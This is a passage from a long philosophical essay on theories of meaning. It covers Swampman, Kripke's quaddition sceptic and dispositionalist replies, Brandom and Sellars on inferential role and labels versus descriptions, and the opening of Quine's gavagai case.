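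Millikan and Neander also compare thought to water. In 1700 people could imagine water that wasn't H2O, but they were imagining something impossible, because water is H2O. Similarly, if having thoughts depends on having a certain history, Swampman can't have thoughts, even if it seems possible that he could. Being someone's offspring does depend on history, since an accidental duplicate of someone's daughter would not be that person's offspring, however closely it resembled her. The comparison shows that our intuition about Swampman could be mistaken, but we would need independent evidence for the teleological theory before concluding that it is.

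Papineau concedes that Swampman might have thoughts, but replies that teleological theories are about what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Schulte objects that if a creature could think without any history of selection, then thinking cannot consist in having such a history, even if every actual thinker has one.

Another response is to define functions without appealing to history. Bence Nanay proposes that, roughly, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's eyes would then have a function from the start, and its brain could have representations. But Nanay's account of functions has attracted heavy criticism.

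Shea's theory suggests a compromise, because it allows functions to come also from learning and from what has helped an individual survive. A newly formed Swampman would have no representations, but if it jumped out of the way of a few cars and lived, the brain states that made it jump could begin to represent cars.

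## Can dispositions settle what counts as a mistake?

Swampman shares none of Davidson's history, but it would call the same things "red" and give the same answers to sums. Anyone who thinks its words mean something may conclude that meaning depends on what a speaker is disposed to do, not on the speaker's history. In *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, Berg (2025) states the simplest version of this view, which is that a speaker means red by "red" if she is disposed to call red things, and only red things, "red".

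Dispositionalism explains how a word can already apply to things that nobody has met. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, imagines people who use "karatakai" for the colour of a certain ripe fruit and then come across a new shade. Nothing they have said so far settles whether the shade is karatakai, but a dispositionalist can say that the dispositions they had before seeing it do. But people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a theory of meaning has to count them as mistakes.

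### Addition and "quaddition"

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein a sceptical argument about whether anyone means anything at all. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. (Your real limit is higher, but you must have one.) Somebody asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" you have always meant not addition but "quaddition", where

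x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Addition and quaddition both give 42 for 12 and 30, and 110 for 55 and 55. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quaddition gives 5. Your past answers fit both functions, so they don't settle whether you should answer 125 or 5 if you want to go on using "+" as before.

The sceptic grants that your arithmetic and memory are sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that he lets you consult every fact about your past mind and behaviour, and asks which of them makes it true that you meant addition. If none does, there was nothing for you to know about what you meant, and the same is true of what you mean now. Kripke found that conclusion intolerable. He suggested on Wittgenstein's behalf that we can still legitimately talk about meaning even if there are no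 facts of the kind the sceptic wanted.

Citing a general rule you learned, such as putting two groups together and counting the result, doesn't help, because the sceptic can ask why "counting" didn't mean something that agrees with counting only for small groups. The dispositional answer looks better, because you were disposed to say 125 and not 5 even before anyone asked you for 68 + 57.

### Kripke's objections to the dispositional answer

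Kripke's first objection is that our dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so large that we would die before we finished reading them, so we have no disposition to add them. The sceptic can therefore redefine quaddition to differ from addition only for such numbers, and everything we are disposed to say will then fit both functions.

Another objection is that dispositions can't account for error. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, she adds 9 and 9, writes down the 8, forgets the 1 and answers 28. We want to say that she means addition and has made a mistake. But if her dispositions determine what she means, she means some other function by "+", for which 28 is the right answer. This is another instance of the disjunction problem.

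Kripke also objects that a disposition is the wrong kind of fact, because it concerns what you will say, whereas what you meant by "+" bears on what you should say. "The relation of meaning and intention to future action," he wrote, "is normative, not descriptive." Philosophers disagree about how strong this "should" is, and some deny that meaning something by a word can put anyone under an obligation. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he had only a hypothetical "should" in mind, such as what you should say if you want to keep to your earlier meaning. This weaker claim is much harder to reject, since it requires little more than a difference between using a word correctly and using it incorrectly.

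### Sums that nobody could finish

Simon Blackburn replies to the first objection that ordinary dispositions also cover endless cases that will never arise. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps you are similarly disposed to add numbers you will never reach. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same sort of glass, but you might need a brain the size of the universe to take in the numbers. With a brain like that you could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say you are now disposed to beat him.

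Jared Warren, who published a detailed defence of dispositionalism in 2020, has a better reply. As Guardo explains it, you may have no disposition to answer "3,997" immediately when asked for 1,091 + 2,906, but you are disposed to work through the columns and arrive at it. Someone adding slowly might die at the fourteenth column of a long sum, but if the digits there are 1 and 3, she is still disposed to add them. Warren says that she has a "composite" disposition to give the sum, because her dispositions for the separate columns would produce it if she put them together, and no step requires a bigger brain.

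The sceptic can still ask why joining the steps in the usual way is what counts, when nobody would live long enough to join them. Warren accepts that his answer about large numbers depends on having a good answer about errors.

### Ideal and normal conditions

Kripke objects to the obvious way of dealing with errors, which is to consider only what a speaker would say in ideal conditions. He argues that we know what the speaker would say in those conditions only if we already know what the speaker means. For example, if the speaker meant quaddition, a longer life and a larger brain would help them to quadd.

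Guardo considers two definitions of "ideal". Under the first, you have a long life and all the extra brain you need. Perhaps you would then always give the sum, but that would be a fact about a brain you don't have. A diamond cup is not fragile just because it would break if it had the structure of glass. Under the second, you have a long life and unlimited paper and pencils. Your brain stays as it is, but some people would then go on making the same mistakes forever. Adjusting the conditions until the answers agree with addition is circular if our only reason for stopping there is that "+" means addition. An appeal to good conditions is not circular if we can list them, such as being sober and rested, without first checking which answers they lead to.

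Warren tries to give such a list. He calls a situation normal if nothing inside or outside the speaker is interfering with her general mental functioning. Her disposition to give an answer is general if she gives it in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind, and stable if the proportion of other answers approaches zero as she rechecks. On his account, a speaker means addition by "+" if she has a general and stable disposition to answer with the sum in normal situations. He states these conditions without using the notion of meaning. The account also correctly counts forgetting to carry in the seventeenth column of a long sum as a mistake, since the speaker would nearly always carry there when clear-headed.

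Smith is a harder case. If she is sober and rested and gets 28 every time she checks, Warren's definition implies that she doesn't mean addition. Warren admits that some errors may remain in normal situations, but Berg replies that if dispositions determine what is correct, nothing could make those answers errors. Berg is right about persistent errors but seems wrong about isolated slips, which are errors by the standard of what the speaker usually does.

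The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal by Henry Jackman that might help with Smith. Jackman thinks Kripke's objections apply only if each meaning depends on a single disposition, and not if all of a speaker's dispositions together determine her meanings. Smith would presumably take back her answer if someone set out two rows of 19 pebbles and had her count them. This is a good reason to think she meant addition. But the theory then needs a way of weighing her tendency to say 28 against her tendency to take it back, and it can't favour the second just because that one leads to the right answer.

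Berg has two further objections to Warren's conditions:

- **Interference.** People do sums differently without oxygen, so why doesn't oxygen count as interfering? Warren answers that human minds evolved and developed in its presence. This is reasonable, but it makes meaning depend on history again. A newly formed Swampman has no such history, so it is unclear what normal conditions would be for it.
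- **Stability.** Suppose you number your attempts at a sum, and consider a function that requires the answer 5 on attempts 2, 3, 5, 7 and every other prime, but the ordinary sum on the rest. Someone who always gives the sum breaks this rule only on the prime attempts. Primes make up 25 of the first 100 numbers but only about 8% of the first million, and their share keeps shrinking towards zero. Her answers therefore meet the stability condition for the strange function too. Warren could insist on the function that fits her answers best, but one that included all her slips would fit better than addition.

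Guardo's main objection would remain even if Warren's conditions picked out addition perfectly. The same person may be disposed to say 125 when sober and 115 when drunk, and she has both dispositions now. Guardo thinks dispositionalists need a reason for saying that some dispositions, such as the sober one, determine what she means and others don't. The reason should be comparable to the evidence from patients with brain damage that neuroscientists can cite when they locate general knowledge in the neocortex. One might answer that other people rely on her sober answers, but this would appeal to more than her own dispositions.

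### Any finite run of behaviour fits many rules

Brandom has a more general objection, the "gerrymandering" objection, which he shares with Kripke. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) explains that it applies to any attempt to reduce norms to regularities in behaviour. Suppose a child writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. These are the first five values of 2n, but they are also the first five values of

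2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)

for any number c. If c is 0, the next number is 12. If c is 1, it is 132. Since c could be anything, the five numbers fit infinitely many rules, and whatever the child writes next will fit one of them. We can't call it a mistake until we have chosen a rule.

If we add the child's dispositions, we can work out what she would write at each later place, at least until she got tired or died. But we still can't work out when she would be wrong, because if the regularity covers everything she would write, nothing she would write can count as a mistake.

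David Lewis thought that some rules are more natural things to mean than others. Adding is more natural than quadding, on his view, because quadding treats large numbers differently from small ones. This explains why quaddition seems so silly. But as Boghossian points out, it isn't obvious that the naturalness of a property such as green has much in common with that of a mathematical function. Lewis's answer also relies on similarities in the world that don't depend on a speaker's dispositions.

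Even describing the dispositions may be a problem. To say that someone responds regularly to "+", we have to treat the mark she saw yesterday and the one she sees today as the same sign. Lane argues in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox* that this assumes an answer to the sceptic's question about signs in order to answer the same question about meanings.

### The child who insists on 42

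Some philosophers conclude that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact, which we can't explain in other terms. Kripke called this view desperate. Hannah Ginsborg looks for a position between it and dispositionalism in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011).

Ginsborg starts with a parrot whose trainer teaches it to say "green", using objects that are all green, opaque and inedible. A typical parrot will go on to say "green" to a translucent green cup or a green apple. The training can't explain this, since the samples fitted other rules equally well, so the parrot must have an innate tendency to generalise from them this way. She thinks children have such tendencies too, but that a child also has a sense that her response is appropriate.

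Ginsborg's main example is a child who has learned to count by twos by copying other people. After 40, the child says 42. When we ask whether she should have said 43, she is puzzled and insists that 42 comes next. She can't tell us that she is adding two, and may not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" Her sense that 42 fits what she said before therefore doesn't come from knowing a rule. Ginsborg calls this kind of fit "primitive normativity".

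Kripke assumes that you can't know you should answer 125 to "68 + 57" until you know that you meant addition. Ginsborg thinks you can be entitled to take 125 to fit your earlier answers before you settle what you meant, just as a child counting by twos is entitled to take 42 to fit after 40. On her account, to mean addition is to be disposed to give sums while taking them to be appropriate in this way. She thinks ideal conditions can't supply this sense of what is appropriate, since salt that fails to dissolve in already salty water hasn't made a mistake.

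The account describes children convincingly, but people can also feel that a wrong answer fits. Smith presumably feels that 28 is right, and an unusual child might be just as sure about 43. Ginsborg replies that we would all tell the child to say 42, and that we are entitled to. If so, the account relies on a difference between fitting and not fitting that it doesn't explain in other terms. She accepts this, since she isn't trying to reduce meaning to purely natural facts. *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019) objects that her answer about very large numbers is inadequate, and that she is wrong to deny that people's understanding of a word guides their use of it.

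### Reliable in the state, unreliable in the county

An example that Alvin Goldman published in 1976 suggests that reliability is not a plain matter of fact. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Henry is driving through the countryside and points out a barn to his son. Brandom, in *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, puts the observer in a county with one real barn and 999 façades that look exactly like barns. By luck, he is looking at the real one. His eyesight and the light are good, and the barn causes his belief in the usual way, but he would have had the same belief in front of any of the façades. Goldman concluded that the observer doesn't know it is a barn, because he can't reliably identify barns there.

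Brandom then supposes that the county is one of a hundred in its state, and that the others have only real barns. If every county has 1,000 apparent barns, the observer would be right about 1 in 1,000 in the county, but about 99,001 in 100,000 in the state. The other states might be full of façades, which would make him unreliable in the country as a whole, and he might be reliable again in the world as a whole. If we count only this one look at this barn, his success rate is 100%. Brandom thinks that each of these figures is objective, but that nothing in the world makes one of them the right one to use.

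He and Goldman are discussing knowledge, but a similar problem arises for meaning. The observer is disposed to say "barn" when he sees a façade, whether or not there are any façades nearby. The simple dispositional account therefore implies that his word means "barn or barn façade", even in a state with no façades. Warren's normal conditions don't exclude façades, because seeing one doesn't interfere with mental functioning. Fodor's asymmetric dependence would exclude them if they fooled people only because barns look that way, but it has the difficulties already described.

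The observer would also take back the word if he walked round the back and found no building. Someone who had meant "barn or façade" all along would have no reason to do so, which makes this better evidence that he means "barn" than any count of barns and façades. But to use it as evidence, we have to treat his second answer as a correction of the first, not as a change of mind about how to use the word.

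### What dispositions can still explain

Meaning may still require dispositions of some kind. Ginsborg points out that if meaning is a basic fact, it is hard to see why people who mean addition usually give the sum. And a child could hardly learn to count by twos from examples if people had no shared tendency to go from 40 to 42.

But people can use some words meaningfully without being disposed to apply them to the right things. Berg adapts a case of Putnam's in which someone can't tell elms from beeches and calls them all "elms". She knows that they are different kinds of tree and that "elm" names only one of them, so it seems wrong to say she means "elm or beech". And since there are no unicorns or dragons, nobody can distinguish "unicorn" from "dragon" by the things each word applies to. People who use these words still have relevant dispositions, such as asking a botanist or inferring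 that an elm is a tree, but these connect the words with other speakers and other words.

Dispositions might also be enough for a thinner kind of content than concepts have. Brandom's argument leaves room for this, since he says in *Articulating Reasons* that he is concerned only with conceptual content. If a parrot squawks "green" at a white card under a green lamp, we can call it a false alarm because the bird wouldn't squawk at that card in daylight, but we chose daylight as the standard. Guardo discusses Brian Skyrms's theory, on which signals get informational content from their users' strategies and don't have to refer to anything. Guardo thinks a theory like this could avoid the question of which dispositions to privilege, provided it gave up the idea of an objectively correct way to use a signal. Whether the squawk then counts as a representation depends on whether being wrong by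 a standard we chose is enough.

Appealing to inference or to other people doesn't automatically answer Kripke's sceptical argument. Boghossian noted that the argument also applies to theories that explain meaning by a speaker's dispositions to infer. A person may be disposed to infer "It is red" from "It is scarlet", but we can still ask what makes that a good inference. Agreement with a community would give a standard outside the individual, though Berg points out that we would then have to explain where that standard comes from.

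## Why do inferentialists say that a label is not yet a description?

Somebody might be able to pick out every elm in a park without knowing that elms are trees, that they are alive, or anything else about them. Inferentialists say that this person has a label for elms but can't yet describe anything as an elm. This is because they explain what a claim means by its *inferential role*, which is what the claim follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out.

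### "Grivey" things and coloured stickers

Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, imagines a wand that lights up if and only if you point it at something "grivey". You try it around the house and find that doorknobs and cats are grivey, while window shades and dogs aren't. With the wand, you may never apply the word wrongly, but you still don't know what you have learned about the cat by finding out that it is grivey.

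Brandom also imagines clearing an attic full of boxes with red, yellow or green stickers. At first you can tell only that boxes with the same colour sticker have something in common. Then you learn that the owner put red stickers on boxes to throw away, green on those to keep, and yellow on those that still need sorting. Now the stickers describe the boxes, because something follows from them. He takes the idea from Sellars, who wrote in 1958 that words describe objects only because they "locate these objects in a space of implications".

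A person with many other concepts can still use a word as a mere label. In his essay on Sellars, Brandom supposes that someone trains him to sort broken pottery into two piles, "ping" and "pong". Every "ping" piece is Toltec and every "pong" piece is Aztec, but he doesn't have those concepts. If his trainer told him to say "Toltec" and "Aztec" instead, he would apply both words perfectly and still not know what they meant.

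These cases show that someone who has only a label understands very little, but they show less clearly that the label has no meaning. A causal theorist could say that "grivey" refers to whatever property makes the wand light up, and that you don't know much about this property. You can even infer a few things from the cat's being grivey, such as that the wand will light up if you point it at the cat again. Murzi and Steinberger (2015), in *Inferentialism*, separate the claim that a word's role in inference determines its meaning from the claim that understanding a word consists in knowing its role. The wand example supports the claim about understanding better than the claim about meaning.

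### Circumstances and consequences

The philosopher Michael Dummett held that the use of a sentence always has two aspects: the circumstances in which it is appropriate to say it, and the consequences of saying it, including what a hearer may infer. He thought a theory of meaning has to cover both.

Brandom compares the sentence "I will write a book about Hegel" with a longer one that puts "I foresee that" in front of it. Whenever it would be appropriate for him to say one, it would be appropriate to say the other. But only the first implies that he will write a book, and that lightning isn't about to kill him. A theory that considered only when it is appropriate to say the sentences would have to give them the same meaning.

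Gottlob Frege's definition of conceptual content, from 1879, explains the difference. Two claims, *p* and *q*, have the same content just when, for any further premises Γ and any conclusion *r*,

*r* follows from Γ and *p* if and only if *r* follows from Γ and *q*.

"I will write a book" follows from the plain prediction but not from the statement about what Brandom foresees, so the two statements have different contents.

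This is a good objection to any theory that explains the meaning of a whole sentence by what prompts people to say it. It is less damaging to Fodor, who explains a thought's meaning by the meanings of its parts. He could say that the sentences differ because one contains an extra word, "foresee", which has its own meaning.

A word can meet Dummett's requirement without having a perceptual response of its own. People apply "gene" and "quark" only as a result of inference, and Brandom still counts them as descriptive. In his view, a term is descriptive only if something follows from applying it.

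### Sellars's moves into, within and out of language

Sellars compared speaking a language to playing a game, and distinguished three kinds of move. In a *language-entry move*, a speaker responds to what she perceives by making a claim that she hasn't inferred from another claim, as when a driver sees a traffic light and says "It's red". She makes a move within language when she infers that she has to stop, and a language-exit move when she acts on this conclusion by braking.

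Brandom finds a two-part account of observation in Sellars's work. To observe that the light is red, the driver needs a reliable disposition to respond to red lights, which a parrot could share. She must also be able to take part in what Sellars called the game of giving and asking for reasons. She doesn't infer that the light is red from anything else, but her report still gets its content from its connections with other claims. It follows that no language could consist only of reports of what people see.

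The account also gives a new explanation of why a perceptual state is about a dog and not about the retinal image of a dog. Brandom's example is a physicist who looks into a cloud chamber, where particles leave trails of vapour, and reports a mu meson. The particle causes a hooked trail, the trail causes an image on her retina, and her report depends reliably on all three. According to Brandom, she is reporting the particle because of what follows from her claim, for instance that the thing is much smaller than a finger, which doesn't follow from a claim about a hooked vapour trail. This explanation is simpler than Fodor's or Neander's, but it works only for those who can draw such inferences, so it doesn't apply to the frog.

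Brandom also uses the account to contrast two ways of learning from someone's words. If John says the traffic light is red, we can infer that the cars facing it should stop. We can also infer that John has a clear view of the light, but this follows from the fact that he spoke, rather than from the content of his claim. We can infer from the parrot's squawk both that something is red and that the bird has a clear view of it. Brandom thinks both inferences are like inferring something from the state of a photocell, whereas John gives us testimony, which we can use as a premise of our own. This contrast describes the difference well but isn't an independent argument for it, because it assumes the parrot hasn't made a claim.

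### A small network for "red"

We can set out part of the inferential role of "red" using only three other words. In this table, "green" means green all over.

| Claim | Follows from | Leads to | Rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's scarlet | (nothing else here) | It's red; it's coloured | It's green |
| It's red | It's scarlet | It's coloured | It's green |
| It's green | (nothing else here) | It's coloured | It's red; it's scarlet |
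| It's coloured | Any of the other three | (nothing else here) | (nothing else here) |

Suppose a friend looks at a card in an envelope and says that it's scarlet. Someone who knows this network can conclude that the card is red without seeing it, and can give "It's scarlet" as her reason. If her friend looks again and says that the card is green, she has to give up "It's red", but she can keep "It's coloured", because that follows from "It's green" too. The parrot can't do any of this, even though it labels the card as well as she does when the card is in view.

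"It's scarlet, so it's red" is a *material inference*, one that is good because of its non-logical words. It has the same logical form as "It's scarlet, so it's heavy", which is a bad inference. Adding the premise that everything scarlet is red would make the first inference formally valid, but Brandom thinks it is already good without that premise, and that people could reason this way before they had any logical words. A word like "if" then lets them state a connection they already relied on in practice. Some material inferences are less certain, such as Murzi and Steinberger's example of inferring that a substance is magnesium because it burns with a white flame.

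A referentialist explains these inferences by what the words refer to. "Scarlet" and "red" stand for colours, and the inference from one to the other is good because everything scarlet is red. As Murzi and Steinberger point out, an inferentialist can agree that "red" refers to red things. The two disagree about whether a word's reference explains its inferential role or the other way round.

The network also shows why Sellars needed both parts of his account. If we add "emerald", which leads to "green" just as "scarlet" leads to "red", we can swap "red" with "green" and "scarlet" with "emerald" without changing the pattern of connections. So these inferences don't determine which word is for the colour of blood and which is for the colour of grass. The speaker's responses to what she sees have to determine that.

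### The tie shop

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars tells a story about John, who works in a necktie shop. John has learned colour words in the usual way, except that he has only ever looked at things in standard conditions. Then the shop gets electric lighting. John shows his neighbour Jim a tie he takes to be green, and Jim takes him outside, where they find that it is blue. John wonders whether electric light changes the colour of ties and daylight changes it back, but Jim replies that this would be a strange kind of change.

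The next time someone asks about the tie in the shop, John's first impulse is to say "It is green", but he suppresses it and says "It is blue". He infers this from what he has learned rather than seeing that the tie is blue. Later he starts to say "It looks green, but take it outside and see."

According to Sellars, John's experience involves the claim that the tie is green, and when John says "It looks green", he attributes this claim to the experience without endorsing it. A speaker can withhold endorsement from all or part of such a claim. Someone who says "The apple over there looks red" endorses the claim that there is an apple over there, but not that it's red. Someone who says "It looks as though there were a red apple over there" endorses neither.

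Brandom thinks this explains why people can't be wrong about how things look to them. John has the same disposition that would normally lead him to call the tie green, but he withholds the claim, so there is nothing for him to be wrong about. Brandom concludes that "It looks green" isn't a report at all. He seems to go further than Sellars, who called it "not only a report, but the withholding of an endorsement" and said it reports what the experience is like. Sellars's version is more plausible, because John could be lying when he says the tie looks green to him, and it is hard to see how he could lie without asserting something.

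A trainer could presumably teach a parrot to squawk "green" at green ties in daylight and "blue" at ties that look green under electric light, so that it got the colours right in both kinds of light. But the parrot wouldn't treat its earlier squawks as mistakes, and it couldn't apply the lesson to someone else's description of a hat in the same light. We had to choose daylight as the standard for the parrot under the green lamp, whereas John applies that standard to himself.

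Sellars drew a stronger conclusion from the story. He thought that a person doesn't have the concept of green just because she says "This is green" when she sees green things in good conditions. She also has to know that the conditions are good for judging colours, which takes "a whole battery of concepts". For her report to express knowledge, she must know as well that her reports of this kind are reliable signs of green things.

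This seems to lead to a regress. She could only know from past observations that her reports are reliable, and those observations would have required still earlier knowledge of the same kind. Sellars replies that her early responses could have been mere habits rather than knowledge, and that she now remembers them and counts them as evidence of her reliability. This stops the regress, but his conditions are still very demanding, since many small children can tell us that the grass is green and few have thought about whether they judge colours reliably.

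The story also casts doubt on whether a parrot could squawk "That's red" exactly when a person would say it. What John is disposed to say now depends on his beliefs about electric light, so a creature without such beliefs might not be able to match him. Brandom similarly finds it hard to imagine that someone without the relevant moral concepts could learn to detect cruelty or courage reliably. A parrot may be able to match a person exactly only for simple words in familiar conditions.

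### Longer labels are still labels

In Dretske's later theory, conditioning could give a parrot's internal state the function of indicating red. Brandom accepts that a learned response is more flexible than an innate one, but he denies that learning turns a label into a description. Although learning explains how the parrot acquired the label, the parrot still infers nothing from it.

Brandom says the same about combining labels. Suppose a bird can already tell red things from green ones and round things from square ones. We then train it to squawk "blick" at anything that is either red and round or green and square. This is harder to learn than "red", and philosophers have often attached great importance to the ability to learn such combinations. But Brandom says the bird has only mastered a compound label. It would be different if the bird could infer "It's round" from "It's blick" and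 "It's red".

By contrast, someone who thinks the thing in her hand is a raspberry and is red can conclude that it's ripe, which she couldn't have concluded from either fact alone. She can then eat it.

Brandom counts eating the raspberry and throwing away a box with a red sticker as consequences, which makes it harder to distinguish labels from descriptions. The beaver's tail slap seems to have a practical consequence too, because other beavers dive when they hear it. Even rust has a regular effect, since it weakens iron. If every regular effect were a consequence in Brandom's sense, almost everything would describe its surroundings. He therefore has to explain what makes something follow from a claim rather than merely happen after it.

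### What speakers infer and what they ought to infer

On causal versions of inferentialism, a word's role depends on the inferences that speakers make or are disposed to make. Gilbert Harman's version uses what he called "long-arm" roles, which include a speaker's causal interactions with her surroundings as well as what goes on in her head. Ned Block defended a version with two factors. One is a state's causal role inside the head, in perception, reasoning and decisions, and the other is its relation to things outside.

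Brandom's version is normative, which means that a word's role depends on what speakers ought to infer. He explains this with the notions of *commitment*, which is what a speaker is answerable for in making a claim, and *entitlement*, which is what she has a right to claim. The network for "red" then works as follows:

- Someone who says that a card is scarlet is committed to its being red and coloured, even if neither has crossed her mind.
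- If she is entitled to say that it's scarlet, she is also entitled to say that it's red, and she can cite "It's scarlet" when someone asks for her reason.
- "It's red" and "It's green" are incompatible, because commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. A confused speaker might commit herself to both, but then she would be entitled to neither.

The two versions treat mistakes differently. Suppose Ann calls a card scarlet and insists that it isn't red. If only her own dispositions count, we have to ask whether she means something else by "scarlet", and we face the same difficulty as with Smith, who always forgets to carry. On Brandom's normative version, Ann is committed to the card's being red whatever she is disposed to say, so other people can tell her that she has contradicted herself. His version can also explain why the beaver's dive doesn't count. The dive regularly follows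 the slap, but the slap doesn't express a commitment that anyone has undertaken.

But Brandom then has to explain where the commitments come from. He says that members of a community keep track of what each of them is committed and entitled to, much as players keep score in a game. Murzi and Steinberger think it's hard to see how we could describe this scorekeeping without already mentioning what people mean or believe, and Fodor and others have made the same objection. Brandom can reply that he never intended to explain norms in purely natural terms. That reply is consistent, but then he has explained meaning only to people willing to take norms for granted, and Dretske and Fodor wanted an explanation without that assumption.

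### How many inferences are enough?

Suppose a two-year-old walks into the living room and says "The house is on fire." Brandom thinks we wouldn't generally take the child to have claimed anything, because he doesn't know what would count as evidence of a fire or what would follow from one. If a five-year-old says the same words, we ask her how she knows and what we should do. Somewhere between those ages, children learn enough about the evidence and the consequences to make the claim.

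Brandom thinks that how much is enough depends on what the community decides. He compares it to the age at which someone can sign for a thirty-year mortgage. A sensible seventeen-year-old may understand the loan better than a careless twenty-two-year-old, but we aren't making a mistake if we let only the older one sign. The comparison works for commitment but less well for understanding, because it assumes that the two can differ in how well they understand the loan, whatever the rules about signing are. A child's grasp of "fire" likewise seems to depend on what she can work out, not on whether adults have decided to take her seriously.

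Timothy Williamson argues that we can't correctly list the inferences a speaker must accept to understand a word. His example is the logician Vann McGee, who rejects *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "If *p*, then *q*" and "*p*" to "*q*". McGee has alleged counterexamples in which one "if" sentence contains another. He may be wrong, but he obviously understands "if". Similarly, if an expert on colour had a theoretical reason to doubt that everything scarlet is red, we wouldn't conclude that she had forgotten what "red" means.

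Murzi and Steinberger point out that Williamson's argument applies only to theories that require people to accept particular inferences. An inferentialist could instead require people to accept many of the inferences involving a word, but not any particular one. McGee would meet that requirement, since he presumably reasons with "if" much as everyone else does outside his special cases. Brandom holds that all of a sentence's inferential connections contribute to its meaning, which makes it harder to explain how people with different beliefs can mean the same thing.

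#### The parrot that adds "so it's coloured"

If we train the parrot to squawk "That's red, so it's coloured", it has just learned a longer noise. It would be more impressive if the bird said "coloured" whenever it heard a person say "red", even with no red thing in sight. But Brandom describes how children learn their first moves within language in almost the same terms. They acquire more dispositions to respond, this time to utterances instead of things. So he can't dismiss this parrot on the grounds that its inference is only a trained response.

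Brandom can say that one such response isn't enough. We could test whether the bird also says "red" when it hears "scarlet", and whether it takes back "red" when someone it has learned to trust says "green". If it failed, we would have good reason to say that "coloured" was another label. But if we kept training it until it passed every test that a five-year-old passes, it would be very odd to insist that it still meant nothing, and Brandom's comparison with children gives him no reason to. The parrot argument is convincing because the parrot in it can do so little. It leaves open whether the bird differs from us in kind or only in how many such responses it has.

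Brandom seems to give both answers. In the essay on Sellars he writes that "light dawns slowly over the whole". But he told Frápolli and Wischin, in *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle* (2019), that he sees "a sharp, bright line" between creatures that have concepts and creatures that don't. Perhaps the two remarks are compatible, because communities whose members give and ask for reasons could differ sharply from those whose members don't, even though each child joins in gradually. But this doesn't explain how a community could have crossed the line.

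### Animals, infants and Evans's Generality Constraint

In the same interview, Brandom said that some apes probably follow norms, and he thought the psychologist Michael Tomasello had shown this about some primates. But to have concepts, in Brandom's view, apes would have to do more than distinguish appropriate from inappropriate behaviour. They would have to keep separate track of others' commitments and entitlements. Brandom said there was no evidence that they do, and by his account Tomasello agreed. He saw no reason in principle why a computer couldn't have concepts, so his objection doesn't depend on biology.

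This is a demanding test for thought. Suppose a chimpanzee watches someone hide a grape under one of two cups, sees that one cup is empty and goes straight to the other. It seems to have reasoned that the grape must be there. Brandom could say that we can describe the chimpanzee as if it had reasoned, but that it hasn't taken on a commitment that anyone could challenge. Anyone who thinks that animals and infants can reason without being able to argue will want a less demanding test.

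Gareth Evans proposed the Generality Constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone can think that *a* is *F*, she must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for any other property *G* that she has a conception of, and that *b* is *F*, for any other object *b* that she can think about. For example, anyone who can think that the card is red and the ball is round should also be able to think that the card is round and the ball is red. The idea is that her thoughts have parts that she can reuse in other thoughts.

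The trained parrot seems to fail this test too. In another context, Sellars describes a code in which every symbol stands for a complete sentence, as a ship's flag can mean "Somebody on board is sick", and no part of a symbol is itself a symbol. The parrot's "That's red" may likewise be a single signal that the bird can't take apart, though we hear three words. The frog's response to flies seems similar, since nothing suggests that a frog can think of a fly as anything other than something to snap at.

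Evans's requirement is weaker than Brandom's because it doesn't involve reasons, other speakers or language. The chimpanzee could perhaps meet it, if it can think of either cup as empty or full, and as near or far away. So could an infant who can't yet speak. You can wonder whether your neighbour's dog is grivey, or whether anything grivey is also heavy, so "grivey" combines with your other words just as "red" does. But you have almost no idea what follows from something's being grivey. If the wand gives you only a label, as Brandom thinks, then being able to combine a word freely with others isn't enough for description.

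Brandom doesn't mind if people say that animals, infants or computer programs have concepts of a kind when they apply labels, as long as those concepts aren't treated as if they had the consequences that descriptions have. This concession makes his view easier to reconcile with the theories of Dretske and Millikan. In *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom explains that he starts from what separates concept users from other creatures, while Dretske and Millikan start from what the two have in common, and he admits that his approach risks doing too little justice to the similarities. He could therefore agree that a frog's brain state represents a fly, and even that it does so wrongly when the frog swallows a pellet, but he denies that the frog has described the pellet as a fly.

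## What do substitutions between words add to responses?

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist visiting people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" and tests this guess by asking "Gavagai?" in various situations to see when people agree. Quine argued that no amount of such testing could show that the word refers to rabbits.

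The test would reveal what Quine called the *stimulus meaning* of "Gavagai" for a speaker. This consists of the set of all patterns of sensory stimulation that would prompt her to agree and the set of all those that would prompt her to disagree. Stimulus meaning describes more exactly a differential responsive disposition whose responses are "yes" and "no". "Gavagai" and "Rabbit", used as one-word sentences, have the same stimulus meaning if they have the same two sets.

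In the passage reproduced in Sacramento State's *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, Quine points out that the two words could still apply to different things. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its undetached parts and a brief stage of its life. The speaker would therefore agree to "Gavagai" on the same occasions whether the word applied to rabbits, their undetached parts or their stages.

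### "Is this the same gavagai as that?"

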